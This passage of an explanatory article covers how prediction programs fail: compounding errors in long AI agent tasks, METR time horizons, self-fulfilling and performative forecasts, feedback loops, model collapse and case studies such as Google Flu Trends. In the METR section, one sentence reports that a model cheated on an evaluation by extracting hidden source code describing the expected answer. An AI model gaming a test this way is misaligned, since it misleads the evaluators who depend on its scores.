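Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the extra error that grows with the square of the task's length. To see why, suppose the program has a small chance ε of making its first error at each of T steps, and does everything wrong from then on. A first error at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps, which adds up to an average of about εT²/2 spoiled steps over the whole task. With ε = 0.001, the program spoils on average about 5 steps of a 100-step drive and 19 of a 200-step drive, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of spoiled steps. If it recovered immediately after each error, it would spoil an average of only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

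The quadratic growth is a worst case, and errors would do less harm on a road where they were easy to recover from. Training can also reduce the harm. Ross and Bagnell let the program take over from the expert gradually, over several rounds, so that it also learned from situations its own errors had caused. This improved its performance in a racing game and a Mario game.

### A very long sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models also get worse as a task goes on. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model added that word's number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within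 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

The growing length of the conversation and the errors already in it were both possible causes. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the less often the models made the next addition correctly, even though the scoring did not penalise them for starting from a wrong total. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and found that larger models were still prone to it. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

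Reasoning models didn't have this problem. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Sinha and colleagues also gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never repaired any, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers noted that further training might change the results. They added that doing well on such sums is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which offer many possible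 actions and often have more than one good plan.

### Repairing errors

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimates a program's overall success rate if the program can notice and undo its errors. AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as editing files and running code, can often do this. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

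*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) warns that checking can also do harm, because a model asked to reconsider its answers can change correct ones to wrong ones. If the agent's checks also make 0.5% of its correct steps wrong, its success rate over 100 steps drops from 90% to 55%. Errors should be easiest to repair when something outside the model, such as a failed software test, reveals them. But some actions, such as selling 35,000 futures contracts, can't be undone.

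The best-known evidence that agents can complete long tasks comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. It gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Only the outcome counts, so an agent may make errors and repair them along the way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Compounding errors did not keep the two later models from completing tasks that take people hours.

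It is unclear from the estimates whether agents got better at avoiding errors or at repairing them. Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human (recounted in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026). The time horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at least 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

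Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, in which the success rate on tasks of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The risk of failure per minute is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and Ord withdrew his proposal in 2026. A falling risk might mean that agents get better at the task as they work and correct their early errors.

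*Within-task hazards of AI agents* disputes this reading, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the risk of failure is always 1% per minute on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half. On one-minute tasks, the average failure rate is 5.5%. On hour-long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the safer half, so an extra minute lowers the average success rate by only about 1% of its value. The risk per minute seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. To measure how risk changes within a task, researchers need to run the same task many times.

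METR's estimates are also uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR little evidence for an upper limit. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

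The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to fail at it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the remaining range. If every minute of human work carried a separate risk of failure, the 30-minute tasks should have been clearly harder.

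As Lee points out, METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, while workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks. Failing one METR task doesn't affect an agent's next task, whereas in tests of linked decisions such as KellyBench, earlier losses carry over. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than such charts suggest. It reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Real work differs from METR's tasks in several ways, so linked events alone can't account for the gap.

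## Events that a prediction changes

In the cases so far, one event or error affected another. A prediction can also affect the event it predicts, as when the baker's forecast of 80 loaves made the shop sell 80.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He applied it mainly to racial discrimination, but illustrated it with an invented story about a bank, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts. In the story, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash.

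A forecast can also be self-defeating. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be fastest and everyone takes it, the road fills up and the drivers find out that the prediction was wrong. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that self-fulfilling predictions are harder to catch, because people rarely question a prediction that came true.

The same article distinguishes two ways a teacher's prediction that a pupil will do well can fulfil itself. The teacher may set the pupil harder exercises, so the pupil learns more, or may just mark the pupil's essays more generously, so the grade rises without the pupil learning more. Someone who sees only the grades can't tell which happened.

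People were making such predictions long before machines did. In 1968, Rosenthal and Jacobson reported an experiment in which they told teachers that a test had identified children who were about to make unusual progress. In fact, they had picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the others. Because the choice was random, the only systematic difference between the groups was what the teachers had heard about them.

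### Can a public forecast be right?

A correct election forecast can exist even if voters react to its publication and react again to each correction the pollster makes. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper that year.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a pollster publishes a forecast of p, a high figure keeps some supporters at home because the race looks safe, and the candidate's share becomes

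f(p) = 0.60 − 0.2 × (p − 0.50)

Suppose a pollster's forecast of 60% leads to a result of 58%. If the pollster publishes 58% instead, the result is 58.4%. But if the pollster publishes 58.33%, the result is also 58.33%, so the forecast is correct even though voters reacted to it.

Such a number exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. At a forecast of 0%, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. Grunberg and Modigliani relied on a more general version of this argument, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and so did Simon.

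Reactions to a forecast do sometimes change abruptly. If all of a bar's regulars stay at home when the forecast is at least half full and all turn up when it is lower, no forecast can be right. One critic of Simon's proof objected that votes come in whole numbers and so can't vary continuously. That matters in a committee of five, but the rounding error is tiny among millions of voters who react gradually.

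In practice, the pollster also has to know f, because the theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but does not show how to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy was otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that "conceptually" at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases. The two claims are compatible, since Jordan showed only that a correct forecast can fail to exist, not that it usually does.

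Governments face a similar problem when they act on a statistical pattern. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people base their behaviour partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour that produced the old data. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might try to create jobs by letting prices rise. But once workers and firms expect higher prices, they build them into wages, and the extra jobs disappear. Keynesian economists disputed whether this explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, but Lucas's logical point, now called the Lucas critique, doesn't depend on that explanation.

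### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought these ideas into machine learning. The name comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise rather than describing one.

Let θ stand for the numerical settings of a model, which determine its predictions. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that results when people use the model with those settings. Unlike in ordinary distribution shift, the deployment distribution therefore depends on which model the engineer chooses. The average penalty that a model incurs on the cases it brings about is its performative risk:

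PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice in this formula because they affect both the predictions and the cases, so a model can be good in two senses. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model would on the cases it produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is tested on the cases that it would produce itself.

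Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They use the current model, collect new cases, fit a new model to them and repeat. If the settings stop changing, the model is stable, because refitting it to the data collected while it is in use returns the same settings.

### A lender's forecast

Suppose a lender predicts the same default rate θ for all its borrowers and charges more interest when θ is higher. Higher interest makes the loans harder to repay, so the actual default rate rises with θ; suppose it equals 0.06 + 0.4θ. The lender starts with a forecast of 5% and after each round uses the default rate it has just observed as its next forecast.

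| Forecast | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.0745 |
| 8% | 9.2% | 0.0837 |
| 9.2% | 9.68% | 0.0875 |
| 9.68% | 9.87% | 0.0890 |
| 10% (stable) | 10% | 0.0900 |
| 0% (optimal) | 6% | 0.0600 |

The forecast approaches 10%, where it is exactly right. Yet the average squared error, counting each default as 1 and each repayment as 0, increases every round. The error would be lowest if the lender predicted that nobody would default, even though some borrowers still would.

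To see why, let a be the actual default rate. The average squared error is

a(1 − a) + (a − θ)²

The term a(1 − a) measures how unpredictable individual borrowers are, and (a − θ)² measures how far the forecast is from the true default rate. At the stable forecast, the two terms are 0.09 and 0. At a forecast of zero, they are 0.0564 and 0.0036. The false forecast adds a small error but lowers interest, so fewer borrowers default and each borrower is easier to predict.

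The forecast with the lowest error happens to be good for borrowers in this example, but in other cases it can harm them. Suppose the loans are much more sensitive to interest, so that the default rate is 0.06 + 0.94θ. A forecast of 100% then makes everyone default, so its error is zero and it is both stable and optimal. Retraining from 5% would slowly lead to it, through 10.7% and 16.1%, if the lender stayed in business. Low prediction error therefore can't be the lender's only goal. A program can reduce its error by describing borrowers better or by making them more predictable, as it does here by making them all default.

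### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here, ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, or how far the distribution of cases can move for each unit of change in θ. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the least curvature of the penalty as θ changes, so when γ is large, the penalty rises steeply as θ moves away from its best setting. β limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change as θ or the data change.

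Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the lender, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so the distance to 10% shrinks from 5 points to 2, then 0.8, then 0.32. With a limited number of borrowers, the observed default rate is noisy. Perdomo and colleagues then guarantee only that the forecast ends up near the stable one, and they require ε to be below γ/(2β). That limit is 0.5 for the lender, so its ε of 0.4 still meets the requirement.

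If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app forecasts the share of drivers who will take a side road, and the actual share is 0.88 − 1.2θ, where θ is the forecast. A forecast of 40% would be correct. But if the app starts at 35%, the actual share is 46%. If it then forecasts 46%, the actual share is 32.8%, and if it forecasts 32.8%, the actual share is 48.6%. Each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the app moves away from the correct forecast, which must exist according to the 1954 argument. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example that works like the half-full bar, in which retraining jumps between 0 and 1 forever.

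Stable and optimal models can't be too far apart if the distribution map is not very sensitive. Another theorem by Perdomo and colleagues limits the distance between them to 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the penalty can change per unit of change in the data. For the lender, this limit is 40 percentage points. The actual gap is only 10 points, but it still makes the stable forecast's error 50% higher than the optimal one's.

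Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines what happens when a model strongly influences the outcome it predicts. He assumes that the outcome equals s, which doesn't depend on the model, plus b times the model's prediction. For the lender, s is 0.06 and b is 0.4. If b is 1 or more, the predictions may grow without limit as the model is retrained. Suppose a video site shows a video more prominently when it predicts a longer watch time, with s = 10 minutes for a good video, s = 5 minutes for a mediocre one, and b = 3 for both. If the prediction for the good video starts at zero, retraining raises it to 10 minutes, then 40, then 130.

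Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. With a penalty of strength δ, the update becomes

new prediction = (s + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

and converges if b is positive and less than 1 + δ. With δ = 6, the predictions settle at 2.5 minutes for the good video and 1.25 for the mediocre one. People actually watch for 17.5 and 8.75 minutes, so the predictions are far too low, but the videos are in the right order. That is enough for a site that only ranks videos, but not for a lender, who needs the actual default rate.

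Even the order can be wrong if the model influences some videos more than others, which Hardt's equations also allow. Without a penalty, a video with s = 10 and b = 0.2 settles at 12.5 minutes and one with s = 8 and b = 0.5 settles at 16, so the worse video ranks higher.

### Kinds of feedback loop

The lender's interest rate changes whether people repay, but a lending decision can feed back in other ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by what the decision changes.

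| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People whom lenders often refuse stop applying |
| Individual | The person | A loan changes someone's ability to repay in future |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | High interest causes a default |
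| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid |

Several of these loops can operate at once. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people deliberately change something to get a better decision. An applicant might open extra credit lines to improve a score without becoming more able to repay, or a student might prepare for the admissions test without becoming better qualified.

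Engineers often call feedback positive if it amplifies a change and negative if it dampens it. Other authors use the same words for good and bad results, which causes confusion. Pagan and colleagues suggest asking whether the system settles and, if so, whether the state it reaches is desirable. Negative feedback can be unstable, as in the side road example, where every correction was in the right direction but too large.

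In one simulation, a site started with 1,000 users, 504 of them from a group with less interest in a certain video. Users who weren't recommended the video left, and the larger a group's share of the remaining users, the more likely the next newcomer was to come from it. After 10,000 steps, the site had only 89 users from the less interested group. In another simulation, the site at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this bias almost disappeared as new clicks improved the site's records. Feedback can correct an error as well as entrench one, although in both simulations the researchers had chosen how users would react.

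### More patrols, more recorded crime

Since 2011, many US cities have adopted programs that predict where and when crime will be high, so that police can patrol there. Critics call these predictions self-fulfilling, because officers record more crime wherever they spend more time. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that this can happen without any change in the amount of actual crime. Similarly, a teacher who expects a student to do well may give higher marks for the same work.

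Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 crimes in North and 10 in South. Each day, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol records one more crime there. After 30 days, North has 41 recorded crimes, about four times as many as South, which still has 10. Each day, the program correctly predicted that the patrol would find crime in North.

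Reports from residents would weaken this effect without removing it. If residents also report one crime a day in each district, the totals after 30 days are 71 and 40. The police could instead count crimes per day of patrol. That rate would be one for North, but they would have no figure for South because no patrol went there. They would need to send some patrols to South, which the program rates as safer, to learn that the districts are alike.

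In 2018, Ensign and colleagues used a mathematical model to study feedback in predictive policing. Such a model can show that sending patrols where past patrols found crime is enough to produce a runaway loop, but not how often this happens in real cities, where departments also use other information and patrols may deter crime. If patrols do deter crime, it could fall in a heavily patrolled district while recorded crime there rises.

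### Accurate forecasts that do harm

In medicine, a prediction can change whether a patient lives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, uses the example of a model that predicts death. If the model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result.

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, and a model labels 100 of them high-risk and 100 low-risk. With full treatment, 60 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients would die. If the hospital takes "high-risk" to mean "will die", the model is right about 60 + 80 = 140 patients, or 70%. If the doctors then withdraw treatment from the high-risk group and 90 of them die, the 30 extra deaths raise the model's accuracy to 85%, because it is now right about 90 + 80 = 170 patients.

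If the model had predicted a 60% death rate for the high-risk group, a more careful check would at first show that the actual rate was 90%. But if engineers retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 90%, and the gap will disappear. The model is then stable in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, and 30 more people in every 200 die than would have died with full treatment. In 2025, van Amsterdam and colleagues drew attention to such prognosis models, which stay accurate while their use harms patients.

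Useful models can look bad for the opposite reason. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the death predictor with a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If it flags patients with a 40% chance of returning and nurse visits cut this to 15%, the model appears to overestimate the risk by 25 points, although the hospital prevented those returns by acting on the prediction. If engineers retrain the model without recording who had visits, it will rate these patients as low-risk. The hospital may then stop the visits, and the rate will return to 40%.

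In both hospitals, the records show only what happened under the treatment patients received. To judge whether a model helps, a hospital needs to know what would have happened under a different treatment, which it can't learn from the model's accuracy.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models learn from text on the web, and a growing share of that text comes from language models. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the damage that can result. In one experiment, they trained a language model on its own output for nine generations. When given a passage about church towers, the model then produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

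One cause is that every finite sample leaves things out. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, a sample of 1,000 words will miss it about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model that only copies the frequencies in its training data will then never use the word, so it won't occur in any later generation's data either. Common words last much longer, so rare cases disappear first, and a model's average performance may even seem to improve as this happens.

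In the jackrabbit experiment, each model learned from the output of the one before it. Developers can also keep old human writing and add new human writing. Other researchers found that keeping the original data while adding synthetic data avoids collapse. The rare word in the example then stays in the training data even if one generation's output lacks it.

Hardt calculated how fast new human text can correct a model that starts out wrong. If each new training set consists of 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% per round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add the same mixture each round, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Each halving then requires the total number of rounds to grow about 1,000-fold (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

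The slow correction is consistent with the finding that accumulated data prevent collapse. Slowness matters when the original data were poor, but if they were good human text, the first model has little to correct. Hardt's calculation assumes that each model reproduces its training data perfectly, so it leaves out the sampling errors that make rare words disappear. It is good evidence that a small share of fresh text can pull a model back towards human writing, but it doesn't show how much a real model needs to keep its rare words.

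### Assumed reactions

The size of these effects depends on how people react to predictions, and the researchers cited here have mostly made assumptions about those reactions. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records but simulated the applicants' behaviour. Each simulated applicant changed details such as their number of credit lines in proportion to the weight the model gave each detail. Perdomo and colleagues also assumed that these changes did not affect who repaid. Pagan and colleagues complain that attempts to prevent harmful feedback largely rest on ad hoc modelling assumptions.

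The standard theory also assumes that the reaction to a given model never changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the environment in this theory has no memory, so a model always produces the same cases, whatever models came before it. Real borrowers carry a record of past defaults, so a lender that returned to its old forecast would not face the same cases as before. Researchers have since extended the theory to environments with memory.

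Kehrenberg and colleagues sort problems by how much engineers know about the distribution map. Engineers who can simulate the map can look for the optimal model without testing models on real people. Otherwise, the optimal model is much harder to find than a stable one, because engineers need to know what would happen under models they have never used. To check whether a model is stable, they need only the cases that it produced.

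The lender can therefore reach its stable forecast without knowing the 0.4 in its formula, but it can't safely choose the optimal forecast without knowing that figure. Suppose it assumes 0.4 and predicts zero defaults, but interest rates have no effect on repayment. The default rate is then 6% whatever it predicts, and the lender has set its interest rates as if every loan were safe. To measure the true figure, it could charge randomly chosen groups of similar borrowers different rates, but some borrowers might then default because of the experiment.

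## Telling the failures apart

A fall in accuracy isn't enough to identify its cause. If a lender's forecasts become less accurate, the economy may have changed, one bankruptcy may have set off others, or the lender's own interest rates may be pushing borrowers into default. These causes violate different parts of the i.i.d. assumption.

### The formal difference

When a program generalises poorly, the cases it meets in use come from a distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P, and Q is the same whatever the program predicts. The distribution map is then D(θ) = Q for every θ, with Q ≠ P. For example, a new office block brings customers to the bakery regardless of the forecast.

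When events are linked, the cases are not independent, so P(z₁, …, zₙ) ≠ P(z₁) × … × P(zₙ), though each case may still come from P. A bank can fail in a recession even if its model's training data contained recessions in exactly the right proportion.

When a program's output affects the events it predicts, the data distribution D(θ) changes with the program's parameters θ, so the difference between the training data and the world depends on that output.

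These conditions can hold at the same time. In Merton's story of the bank run, the prediction that the bank will fail causes it to fail, and each withdrawal also prompts others.

### Two ways to lose nine points

The cause of a failure does not determine how abrupt it is. Suppose two programs that read X-rays are each right in 90% of cases, and both fall to 81% when the hospital buys a new scanner. Program A is now right 81% of the time for every kind of patient. Program B is still right 90% of the time for the nine-tenths of patients without metal implants, but always wrong for the tenth who have them, which also averages 81% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 0%).

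Only B is brittle. It is also easier to fix, because once staff notice the pattern, they can send patients with implants to a radiologist and use B for everyone else. No similar rule would fix A. Until someone notices, though, B is more dangerous for patients with implants, because a repeat scan will produce another wrong answer.

Each program makes 190 errors in 1,000 cases. If the hospital sorts the cases by implant, it will find that B fails on all 100 patients with implants and A on 19. If it sorts them by day of the week, it will probably find an error rate of about 19% every day for both programs. Breaking down an average error rate exposes an abrupt failure only if someone picks the right categories.

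### Four tests

An engineer can run a program silently, recording its predictions while people decide as before. Errors in a silent run can't come from the program's influence, so they suggest that the program generalises poorly. Errors that appear only once people act on the predictions suggest self-affecting events. In the earlier example, where a lender's forecast of 5% led to a default rate of 8%, a new forecast of 8% would be exactly right in a silent run. Once the lender used that forecast to set interest, the default rate would rise to 9.2%.

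A recession that began in the same week could produce the same rise. To rule this out, the lender can use the new forecast for a randomly chosen half of its borrowers and the old one for the rest, since a recession would affect both halves alike. Comparing borrowers the program rated risky with those it rated safe would not work, because the program sorted them by their differences.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, worked out how many cases such an experiment needs. If α₀ and α₁ are the default rates under the two predictions, the number of borrowers in each group is

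N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.84 is the threshold for a significant result at the 5% level in a chi-squared test. To tell a default rate of 10% from one of 15%, the lender needs about 336 borrowers per group. To tell 10% from 11%, it needs about 7,200. Even these numbers are optimistic. They put the average result right at the threshold, so about half of such experiments would miss the effect. The lender would need roughly twice as many borrowers to detect it four times out of five.

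Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. They tried their test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items on the page at random. Position seemed to affect men's clicks (p = 0.014) but not women's (p = 0.87). The effect on men was so small that the test detected it only about half the time in samples of 100,000. Position was also only a stand-in for a prediction. The researchers used it because they knew of no dataset made for the purpose.

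Even a large experiment can miss an effect that differs between people. If a high forecast makes some borrowers default and frightens an equal number into repaying, the experiment's two groups will have the same default rate.

One way to test whether errors are linked is to compare how much the daily error count varies with how much it would vary if the errors were independent. Suppose a program handles 200 cases a day and gets 5% wrong. The daily count will average 10, and if the errors are independent, its standard deviation will be √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. If the standard deviation over many days is actually 10, the variance is about ten times what independence predicts, which implies a correlation of about 0.05 between errors on any two cases from the same day. The test can't distinguish errors that cause one another from errors that share an outside cause, such as a power cut.

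Finally, an engineer can change only the surface of the input, for example by rewording a question without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, the program is sensitive to details that a person would ignore. If it doesn't, the failure probably has another cause. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports how three changes affected a program that sorts user requests. Its accuracy rose by 0.1 points when the language switched from Portuguese to English, fell by 6 points when new topics appeared, and fell by 9.5 points when two pairs of categories swapped labels. The program therefore passed a demanding surface test but did poorly when the right answers changed. These figures measure "selective" accuracy, which covers only the requests that the program was confident enough to answer, so they don't show whether it declined more requests in English.

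### Detecting drift that a program causes

Engineers often have to look for these failures in a data stream, where new cases keep arriving. They call a change in the stream's distribution "drift". *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes performative drift, which the program's predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, which has some other cause. Standard software can detect drift but can't tell which kind it is.

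The CheckerBoard method replaces the program's predictions with a fixed pattern. Suppose a lender divides loan applications into small and large. For the first 1,000 applications, it approves every small one and refuses every large one. For the next 1,000 it does the opposite, and it keeps swapping. If approvals attract similar applicants, the share of small applications will grow while the lender approves them and shrink after the swap. There is no reason to expect intrinsic drift to follow this timetable. The method compares the first 100 cases of each period with the last 100, then tests statistically whether the changes follow the pattern.

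In simulations, CheckerBoard usually detected performative drift unless it was very weak. When there was none, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. The researchers consider this low, although the test's significance level was 1%. The method also failed on credit card data in which 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

Monitoring a program's error rate, the most common method, worked less well. A standard detector of this type missed the performative drift in every simulation, because a self-fulfilling loop can lower the error rate.

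CheckerBoard has to run early, because it has no change to detect once a program and its cases have settled into a stable state. It also has to give some people answers that the lender knows are wrong. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real data with known performative drift, so they had to add it to existing datasets. How well the method works in practice is therefore unknown.

### When past records are enough

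Experiments on borrowers or patients can be costly or unethical, so it would help if engineers could learn the effect of predictions from existing records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proved that this is impossible in general if the program always gives the same prediction for the same facts.

Suppose a school predicts that a pupil who studies x hours a week will score 5x points in an exam, and the scores turn out to be exactly 5x. Studying may have produced the whole score, pupils may have lived up to what their teachers expected, or each cause may have contributed half. All three explanations fit the records perfectly, because the school never gave different predictions to two pupils who studied the same hours. The explanations would lead to different results if the school changed its formula to 4x. A pupil who studies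 12 hours would then score 60 points under the first explanation, 48 under the second and 54 under the third.

If the prediction contributes a share α of its own value to the outcome, a model fitted to the old records ignores this effect. Its extra squared error is α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. For the 12-hour pupil under the third explanation, the extra squared error is 0.5² × 12² = 36, or a miss of 6 points.

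Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the records are enough:

- The predictions contain some randomness. If the school had added a few random points to each prediction, it could check whether pupils with the same hours and higher predictions scored higher.
- The prediction formula is more complicated than the direct effect. If studying adds the same number of points for every hour but the formula has a curve in it, then a matching curve in the scores must come from the predictions.
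- The predictions fall into separate categories. If the school only predicts "pass" or "fail", it can compare pupils just above the cut-off with nearly identical pupils just below it.

The last two methods depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records. One is that the effects of studying and of the prediction simply add up. If they don't, the comparison at the cut-off is reliable only for pupils near it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using such estimates for small changes to a model rather than large ones. All three methods work only if the organisation recorded its predictions.

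### Football without crowds

Football forecasts during the pandemic are a fairly clear example of poor generalisation. In 2018–19, the last full season before the pandemic, home teams won 181 of the 380 matches in England's Premier League. In 2020–21, when health rules kept nearly all crowds out, home teams won 144 and away teams won 153. A forecast based on the usual home advantage would have rated home teams too highly. This was concept shift, because the same two teams at the same ground now had different chances of winning.

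Governments set the rules, so the forecasts would have been just as wrong in a silent run. Their errors would also have tended in the same direction from match to match, because they shared a cause. A gambler who relied on the forecasts could have lost far more than if the errors had been independent.

The size of the change is less certain. If matches are independent, a drop of 37 home wins is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. But Benz and Lopez studied 17 European leagues in 2021 and found that home advantage fell in some but not in others.

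### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate, from web searches, the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It failed at least twice, probably for different reasons.

The first failure came in the spring of 2009, when a new flu strain, H1N1, began to spread. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the estimates with official figures. The correlation had been 0.91 in earlier years but was 0.29 in the first wave of the pandemic. The model had learned from ordinary flu seasons, and nearly half of its search volume concerned complications such as pneumonia. In 2009, people searched for these less than the model expected, perhaps because the outbreak began in warm weather.

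This looks like distribution shift, and new data helped. When Google added the first months of the pandemic to the training data, the correlation for the first wave rose to 0.95. That figure overstates the new model's accuracy, because the model was trained on data from that wave. The second wave is a better test, although its first weeks were also in the training data. The new model's typical error on the second wave was less than a third of the old model's.

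In the winter of 2012–13, Flu Trends greatly overestimated the amount of flu and put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. The problem had started earlier, and the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Each week's error also helped predict the next, so the errors were not independent.

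Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that alarming news led healthy people to search for flu. *Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014) argues that search data become less reliable the more people's searches depend on what others are doing, which would make this a failure of linked events. But a panic that winter can't explain errors that began in 2011. Google also kept changing its search engine, 86 times in June and July 2012 alone, and some of its changes added suggestions for further searches. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) concludes that a gradual loss of accuracy played a major role in the errors of 2011–12.

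Google's changes to its search engine are hard to classify. They altered the company's own data, but the flu estimates did not cause the alteration, so under the formal definition it is ordinary distribution shift. The shift would have been self-affecting if people had searched for flu because they saw a high estimate. Google could have tested for this by withholding the estimates from some randomly chosen regions.

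### The Epic sepsis model

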